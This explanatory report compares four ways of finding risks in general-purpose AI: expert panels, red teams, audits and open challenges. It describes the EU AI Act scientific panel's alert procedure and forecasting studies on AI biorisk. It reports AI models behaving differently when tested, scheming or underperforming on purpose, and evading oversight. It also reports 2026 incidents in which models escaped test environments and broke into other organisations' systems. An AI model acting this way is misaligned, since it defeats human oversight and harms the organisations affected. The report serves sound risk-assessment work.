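# Expert panels, red teams, audits and open challenges as ways of finding risks in general-purpose AI

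## The four methods and how they can be compared

General-purpose AI models and systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, producing images and operating a computer. They include the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Developers, governments and outside researchers look for safety risks in these systems in four main ways. Expert panels judge evidence, red teams attack a system to make it fail, technical audits examine a system or a developer's claims about it, and open challenges invite anyone who qualifies to report failures. The methods differ in how deeply assessors can look, how far other people can check the result, and how quickly the work can be redirected to a new kind of risk.

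### Why the risks are hard to list

Safety engineers normally start with a product's intended use and ask what could go wrong in that use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines where each standard stage of risk management runs into difficulty with the most capable ("frontier") general-purpose systems. The difficulties start with the intended use, because other companies use the same model in health care, finance or education, connect it to new tools and retrain it for their own purposes. Most organisations also do not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their system.

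Developers also learn much of what a model can do only after they have trained it, because its abilities come from patterns it learns from very large amounts of data rather than from instructions that engineers write. The mathematical objective used in training, such as predicting the next word, captures only part of what the developer wants. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge. Testing after training reveals only part of what a model can do, because later users may give it better tools, more attempts or more computing time than the testers did, and some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently when tested.

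Many harms depend on people and institutions outside the model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. The retrained models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than their counterparts to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests. Records of past accidents only partly make up for what these tests miss. Databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so, as Ziosi and colleagues note, they favour events that draw public attention, and they contain nothing about unprecedented events.

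### Who does the work and what they deliver

An expert panel identifies or rates risks using its members' judgement. The members usually work from evidence that others have produced, such as papers, test results and incident reports, and deliver a written assessment, a ranking or a set of probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* has a panel of this kind. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its members, who gave technical feedback on the draft. Some panels use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting experts' numerical estimates, letting the experts revise them and combining the results. The Delphi method, which uses a series of questionnaires to lead a panel towards consensus, can be used for this.

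A red team is a selected group that tries to make a system fail or cause harm, to find weaknesses before others do. Its members test the system directly, with whatever access the developer allows, and report the failures they have produced. Microsoft's red teams have attacked more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes this work as emulating real-world attacks on whole products, including the parts outside the model. Participants at a workshop for the UK government said that people use the term "red teaming" loosely (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, 2023). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found no consensus on the practice's scope, structure or assessment criteria.

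A technical audit examines a model, or a developer's safety claims, against a stated question or standard, with agreed access and a reported conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit more narrowly, requiring an outside auditor and deep access to non-public information. Among the first audits of a frontier developer, it counts the review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Bengio and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to include a company's formal reviews of itself.

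An open challenge publicly invites anyone who meets its entry rules to find and report failures, often for prizes. Participants work with the system the organiser provides and submit many separate reports, which the organiser must sort and judge. One form is the bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reports of vulnerabilities. Another is the competition, such as the Generative AI Red Team challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses that challenge as a case of red teaming, and *Reality Check* (2025) lists "public red teaming" as a form of red teaming. The two methods differ in that an organiser selects the members of a red team, while an open challenge admits everyone who qualifies.

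### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

Any of the four methods can serve several purposes, and much disagreement about their worth comes from mixing the purposes up.

- Discovering an unknown risk means finding and describing a way to harm that nobody had on the list. Risk-management standards call this risk identification.
- Estimating a known risk means working out how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, which the standards call risk analysis.
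- Testing a safeguard means checking whether something that should lower the chance or size of harm, such as refusal training, a filter or monitoring, holds up under pressure.
- Verifying a claim means establishing whether a developer's statement is true, for example a figure for the computing power used in training.

Success at one job is weak evidence of success at the others. A red team that gets past a filter has tested a safeguard but may have learned nothing about how much harm would follow. Participants in the workshop reported by Hicks and colleagues thought red teaming was useful for assessing known risks but weak at finding unknown or chronic ones. Verification is also limited, because a true claim can be trivial. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says it thought about safety before releasing a system, and they want auditors to apply outside standards as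 well as check companies' claims.

AI lags furthest behind older industries in estimating risk. Ziosi and colleagues quote a US aviation criterion under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of skill at which they promise extra safeguards. A capability test measures what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who uses the model, what else they need to cause harm, and which defences are in place.

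The industry's own classifications divide this work differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms that cover most of the company's work with third-party assessors, which are organisations outside the developer. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to assess a capability and reaches its own conclusion. In a methodology review, outsiders judge the company's methods and evidence without repeating the experiments, as they did for the gpt-oss models. In probing by subject experts, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score it in surveys, as they did for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI distinguishes this probing from red teaming, a term it reserves for stress tests of specific safeguards. However, the two overlap, because the specialists work directly with a model as a red team would and,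 by OpenAI's account, "stress-tested" the company's claims about how much the model could help a novice. They also exercise judgement as an expert panel would.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts outside assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, assessors work within the developer's own framework. They re-run its tests, or review the design of those tests or the argument from results to safety conclusions. In robustness work, assessors examine the same safety claim with different methods, either open-ended assessment or adversarial testing (red teaming). In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

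When reading results, it matters whether assessors confirmed a claim or tested its robustness. Two teams that run the same flawed test will agree. A review of the test's design may expose the flaw but, as the Forum acknowledges, cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. OpenAI's methodology review falls under confirmation and its independent evaluation under robustness, while probing by subject experts could count as robustness or supplementation. Readers can therefore learn very little from a label without knowing what the assessors did and what they could use.

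### Depth, rigour and flexibility

Depth is how far a method lets an assessor see into a system or along the path from a capability to a harm. A method can go far in one of these directions and hardly at all in the other. An expert panel can reason all the way from a model's skill in biology to the number of people at risk without examining the model itself. Red teamers work directly with the system, but according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), their exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. This leaves open whether a person could act on that content, and red-team reports rarely include a comparison with what the same person could do with an ordinary web search.

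Rigour is how far other people can check a result, repeat it and estimate its error rate. A single failure may be easy to reproduce, but the outcome of a whole red-teaming exercise is much less stable because it depends on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. Contracts can also limit rigour. OpenAI requires assessors to submit work for its approval before they publish, so outsiders can check only what passes that review. OpenAI says the review protects confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result.

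Flexibility is how quickly people can redirect a method to a risk nobody specified in advance. A red team can change its line of attack halfway through. An auditor who starts from a stated question under a negotiated contract has less freedom to change direction, though the fixed question makes the answer easier to check. A panel can consider any subject on which someone has produced evidence.

How deeply an assessor can examine a system depends mostly on their access level, meaning what they are allowed to use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for information about how a system was developed. The levels are listed below from shallow to deep.

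| What the assessor may use | Usual label | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, with safeguards on | Black-box | Failures that ordinary users can meet |
| A version without safeguards, often a "helpful-only" model that answers any request | Black-box or outside-the-box | Abilities that refusals would hide |
| The reasoning text a model writes before its answer | Black-box or grey-box | Signs of deliberate underperformance or scheming |
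| The model's internals, from output probabilities to full weights | Grey-box to white-box | Hidden behaviour that questions alone may miss |
| Training records, documents, logs and staff | Outside-the-box | A check on the developer's account, and hints on where to look |

The bottom row is more a different kind of access than a further step, since an auditor may read training records without having access to the model's weights. The double labels reflect a disagreement between sources. Brundage and colleagues class reasoning text as grey-box, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists it under black-box.

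Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model from the information and time that an assessor needs. Assessors with deeper access overlook fewer dangerous capabilities, because they can retrain the model to bring out hidden behaviour or search its internal states directly. Deeper access also raises the risk of leaks. Time is often scarcer than access. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

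According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025. The highest level of access has since increased. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

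### The miss rate

The miss rate is the share of a system's risks that a method fails to find. It is the most useful number to have about any of the four methods, but almost nobody has it. Suppose a red team reports 12 flaws. The team missed a fifth of the flaws if the system has 15 and nine tenths if it has 120, but its report would be the same in both cases. When the team finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been weak. Bengio and colleagues warn that a lack of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, and Brundage and colleagues add that the worst failure an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

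Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts are enough to bring its chance of a clean result just below 5% (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). If it gives one in 1,000 prompts, this takes about 3,000 prompts. Over 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has about a 59% chance of a clean result, and one that fails once in 2,000 has about a 77% chance. A clean result should therefore multiply the odds that one is facing the worse of these two models by about 0.77 (59% divided by 77%), where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence at all.

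The arithmetic assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, but real attackers adapt, and a skilled search can do far better. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model and once in ten against a safe one. A single failed attempt by that campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both models, its failure would provide no evidence of safety. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring real ones requires models already known to be safe or unsafe.

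Ground truth is an independent answer against which findings can be scored. Researchers can create it by planting a flaw and asking others to look for it. The score then holds for flaws like the planted one, but may not apply as well to flaws that arise naturally.

When the true number of flaws is unknown, the overlap between two searches can be used to estimate it roughly. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and software engineers have long used the technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked proof, gives a standard formula for the estimated total, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items found by each search and m is the number found by both. Two red teams that found 20 and 15 flaws, with 5 in common,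 would have found 30 different flaws out of an estimated 55.

The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent and every flaw is about equally easy to find. It comes out too low when both teams find the same easy flaws, because the overlap is then large, and too high when each team looks where the other does not. The same study cites an earlier experiment that searched for citations by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, largely because an author has to use just one of the two. An expert panel and a red team may overlap little for a similar reason, so a small overlap between them would be poor evidence that many risks remain undiscovered.

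## A standing expert committee: the European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's scientific panel has a stronger position than most expert panels on AI, whose advice nobody has to answer. If a majority of its members suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a serious risk, they can send a formal warning to the regulator, which then has two weeks to decide whether to act. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, established the panel. Its 60 members advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the national authorities that supervise AI products.

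### Members and tasks

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, took almost a year to assemble the panel. It began the search on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), which has a professor on the panel. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

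The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's working rules. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three nationals on the panel, provided that suitable candidates apply. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries. Based on the nationalities in the Commission's public list, 49 of the 60 members do. The other 11 include citizens of the United States, Britain, Canada and China. Most members work at universities, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is at the University of Cambridge.

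Members serve in a personal capacity for a two-year term, which the Commission may renew. During that time they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The ban does not cover past jobs. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and a member of the panel, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Extending the ban to past jobs would exclude some of the people who know best how developers test their models.

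*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the panel's tasks. Members warn the AI Office of risks, help to develop methods for evaluating models, and advise on which models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They also help national authorities on request. For each task the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Members can also start work on their own initiative, including on a warning, but the regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

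### How a qualified alert works

The Act calls the panel's formal warning a qualified alert. *Article 90*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the legal grounds for an alert and lists what an alert must contain. The implementing regulation adds the procedure.

1. The panel must have reason to suspect one of two things. Either a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities in question if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also decide that a model below that figure has equivalent capabilities or impact.
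2. Members draft the alert. It must give a point of contact at the company, describe the relevant facts and state the panel's reasons. It may include information that members have gathered themselves.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 of 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, and the AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the AI Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only once the alert is complete.
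5. The AI Office either closes the alert or uses its enforcement powers. It can request documents from the developer, evaluate the model, or ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on the measures.

The panel needs only grounds for suspicion, so it can warn of a risk before anyone has proved it. It also needs 31 members to agree, which is harder. The regulation lets the panel adopt rules for voting by silence, in which members who do not object count as agreeing, which could make a majority easier to reach.

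The AI Office also does not have to do anything with an alert beyond considering it. The regulation requires the office to give the panel reasons when it refuses a panel request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

### What evidence the panel can get

The panel has to ask the Commission to order a company to hand over documents. Before making the request, the rapporteur for a task needs the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, and must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, weighing the request against the company's trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the developer.

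Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the requested documents, and only for a limited time. If an alert relied on these documents, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would have to trust their colleagues' account of them. Members who draft an alert on their own initiative also seem to need an official rapporteur before they can obtain documents this way, because under the regulation only a rapporteur may request them.

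| Evidence | Can the panel get it alone? | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and developers' public reports | Yes | Somebody must have published it |
| Statements at a public hearing | Partly: three members can ask the chair for one | The chair and secretariat arrange it, and witnesses choose whether to come |
| Tests of models that anyone can use | Yes, with members' own time and equipment | Nobody |
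| A developer's internal documents and incident records | No | The AI Office, the Commission and the developer |
| Tests that need special access to a model | No | The Commission must open an evaluation, and may appoint panel members to carry it out |

The panel therefore has little in-depth expertise of its own on the models, and it relies on the AI Office for evidence from inside companies. The AI Office in turn relies partly on outside specialists. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired several, including METR, to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

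### The panel's first six months

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, which it judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

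On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports an interview in which she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests.

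After the meeting the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which was a subject of the October meeting. The Commission has not said whether the panel used the formal procedure that needs 20 members. The panel may instead have suggested questions for requests that the AI Office was already preparing.

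The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. Members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Nearly six months after they were appointed, the members were still deciding what their first substantial work should cover, and their main known contribution to enforcement was a set of questions.

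The Commission has not announced a qualified alert. Its page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions none, and neither does its account of the November meeting. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation does not expressly require the secretariat to publish alerts. If it has issued none, the members may have seen no serious risk, lacked the evidence to describe one, or failed to reach a majority. They also had less reason to send an alert about the summer's incidents, since the AI Office was already investigating.

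By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. If the exemption covers such tests, the panel will be much less likely to obtain evidence about unreleased models, where some of the most serious failures may first appear.

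### A panel that reviews published research

The *International AI Safety Report*, the review by Bengio and colleagues, comes from a different kind of committee. Governments commissioned it after the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. Writers and specialist contributors draft the text from published evidence. The nominated advisers comment on the drafts, but the independent experts who write the Report have full discretion over its content. They describe the evidence and the options but do not recommend particular policies.

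The two committees also treat disagreement differently. The Report does not need a majority for each finding, so it can present competing views side by side and identify missing evidence. On employment, for example, it describes some economists who expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, and others who expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages. The EU panel must make a single decision on whether to send an alert. The implementing regulation does not provide for dissenting opinions, so if 25 members thought a model dangerous and 35 did not, there would be no alert and perhaps no public sign of the split.

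The Report is easier for outsiders to check than an alert, because readers can trace its claims to published sources, while an alert may depend on confidential documents. An alert must also give reasons but need not give a probability, so researchers could not score it later as they do numerical forecasts. But the Report's writers cannot demand a company's records, and no regulator has to respond to their findings. Their evidence also becomes outdated quickly. They issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the field, and the second edition still came out months before the incidents of the following summer.

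### Arguments for and against committees

An expert committee can consider harms that tests of a model cannot measure directly. Testers can measure whether a chatbot changes people's opinions in an experiment, but they cannot run an election twice to see whether the chatbot changed the result. Similarly, they can check a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, but nobody will stage an attack to find out how much the model helped. Experts from several fields can combine such partial results into an argument about how a capability could lead to harm. That argument may contain several untested steps, and agreement among experts does not make them true. This is a reason to doubt a panel's conclusions about likelihood and severity, but it matters less when the panel is deciding what to investigate, because members can identify the weakest step and ask the AI Office to have someone test it.

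Committees can also weigh evidence that supports more than one explanation. A separate panel of 40 experts, which the UN General Assembly created and Bengio co-chairs, examined the OpenAI incident in September. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two explanations: OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and, more seriously, current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own. Better isolation of models during tests would address the first problem, but the second would require changes to training. Successfully repeating the break-in would not show how much each problem had contributed, so somebody has to compare the incident with other research.

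The third advantage is authority. OpenAI and Anthropic could decide what to include in their voluntary documents, but a formal request from the Commission is binding. Companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by giving incomplete or misleading answers, risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The panel's questions become binding only if the AI Office adopts them. If the office ignored the panel, the panel could do little beyond publishing an opinion.

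Speed is an obvious weakness. The special meeting took place more than two months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. Recruitment was mostly a one-off delay, and members may begin an alert at any time, but an alert that depends on a developer's documents would still be slow. The AI Office may take two weeks over the request for information and another two over the alert, the developer needs time to answer, and the panel needs time to vote. The panel is therefore better suited to risks that build up over months than to decisions about a release that is a week away.

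A more serious problem is that the panel depends on evidence that companies disclose. It can ask a company for every breach of containment, but the company can report only the breaches it has noticed, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the list is complete. Fines discourage lying but do nothing about failures the company missed. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as figures for computing power and evaluation results. Farrell, whose argument appears in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, recommends strengthening the scientific panel together with third-party evaluations, and combining the EU's legal powers with technical expertise like Britain's. Both proposals would give the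 panel evidence that is independent of the company it is examining.

Finally, a committee's findings depend on who sits on it. The nationality rules spread seats across Europe but do not prevent members from sharing a background. Five of the 60, including the chair, are current or former members of one research centre at the University of Cambridge. Bengio sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement among the three bodies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no members in common. The Commission also chooses the EU panel's members and rapporteurs, and the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat. The rules offer some protection, since five members are far short of the 31 votes that an alert needs, and anyone can read the declarations of interest. But those declarations cover financial and professional ties, so they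 do little to help find a risk that all 60 members overlook because of their training.

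## Expert forecasts checked against a test: AI and biological risk

Some groups of experts, unlike the EU's panel, give their judgements as probabilities and dates that others can check later. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated how much AI might raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic and predicted when AI would match leading virologists on a difficult test. The median forecast was later than 2030, but AI had already reached that level when the institute released the study.

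### How a Delphi study produces a number

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to record each expert's opinion before the group can influence it. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe the procedure in *Scalable Delphi*.

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary, including the reasons behind unusually high or low estimates.
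3. The experts revise their estimates. The facilitator can repeat the feedback until the answers settle.
4. The organisers combine the final estimates into one.

Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to dictate the group's answer, and the written reasons let an outlier who knows something the others don't persuade them. The method is slow and expensive. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

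The last step, combining the estimates, can change the result as much as the experts do. Suppose five experts put the annual probability of a disaster at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their mean is 1.29%, or about once in 78 years. Their median, the middle estimate, is 0.3%, or about once in 333 years. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.0038, which converts to a probability of 0.38%.

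| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% | 1.29% | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| The same, but the highest expert says 10% | 2.29% | 0.3% | 0.44% |
| The same as the first row, but the lowest expert says 0.0005% | 1.28% | 0.3% | 0.15% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried expert, whose 5% estimate makes up more than three quarters of the sum. One expert who is almost certain nothing will happen can sharply lower the geometric mean. The median doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, even if the best-informed expert gave one of them.

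A government deciding how much to spend on prevention has a reason to prefer the mean of the experts' forecasts, because if each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the probability it faces. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five experts have similar evidence and their forecasts differ because of errors that multiply. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so its main figures give no extra weight to the few experts who think the danger is very large.

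### What the experts predicted

The study's participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Workshop attendees may worry about the danger more than their colleagues do, although the superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts.

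Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year without assuming any scenario and 1.5% a year if AI matched that team by early 2026.

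The estimate with safeguards is for a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The figure fell to 0.4% if three safeguards were in place: AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals); the most capable models were proprietary, so that users could not download them and remove the protections; and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

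### The test result

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, worked with the institute to compare AI with the virologists, and they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second level in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. By the winter of 2025–26, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were outperforming human experts on the virology test, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats.

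The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about a capability that others could measure. An expert who gave both median answers, a baseline risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026, would have been inconsistent to put the chance of a pass by then above 20%, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. On learning that AI had passed, this expert should have raised the baseline to about 1.5%.

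The expert might reasonably have revised the risk estimate by less. AI could have passed the test early because it was advancing faster than expected throughout biology, which would support a higher estimate, or because the test was a poorer guide to practical skill than it had seemed, which would support a lower one. The survey's conditional question did not distinguish between these explanations.

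The test result also does not show that 0.3% or 1.5% was wrong, and the events of 2028 will provide little evidence either way. A year without such an epidemic is 99.7% likely if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% likely if it is 1.5%. Even at a constant annual risk of 1.5%, the chance of having no such epidemic would fall below 5% only after about 200 years. Researchers can check the dates in a forecast like this one, but they have to assess the probabilities of rare disasters by testing the reasoning behind them.

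### A trial in the laboratory

One assumption behind the higher estimates is that AI would help inexperienced people do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. They had eight weeks to complete three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had expected before they saw the results.

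| Median forecast or result | Completed all three tasks, internet only | Completed all three tasks, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to five people out of 76 and four out of 77. These are too few successes to rule out that AI helped a little, or that it hindered. But the result is strong evidence against the median forecast, which implied about 21 successes in the AI group.

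The virologists made the largest errors, mainly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30% to do so, and seem to have underestimated how hard their own work is for beginners. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. Parry and colleagues caution against concluding that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge, because there were only 17 virologists.

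The two checks found that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a novice with lab work. Assuming that AI is always more capable than experts expect would have improved the first forecast but made the second worse.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The question was about outbreaks, accidental or deliberate, that cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so it was slightly broader than the earlier study's. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimated probability for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

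Before the trial, the middle half of the 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey. This agreement may partly reflect the evidence and partly reflect people moving towards their peers. The survey cannot separate the two effects because participants received the evidence and their peers' estimates together.

The forecasters said their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the other group. They expected the AI group's success rate to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are easy to check by repeating the trial, which would be useful because the models in it are now more than a year old.

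### Estimating cyber risk

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has used expert estimates to link AI test scores to damage from cyberattacks. Its first attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered only one step in an attack, estimating the chance that a criminal group succeeds in making the malware. Experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They then considered five security puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if its AI could reliably solve that puzzle but none harder.

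The organisers split the experts into two groups and gave both the same material. One group concluded that an AI able to solve the harder puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that isolated puzzles were a poor guide to a real operation, in which many problems are connected. Lorenz and Fritz later compared the groups' estimates and found an average difference of 16.6 percentage points. Each group had settled on its own argument during discussion, so talking may have reduced disagreement within the groups while increasing it between them. Only seven experts answered every question, and the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were asked.

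Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part.

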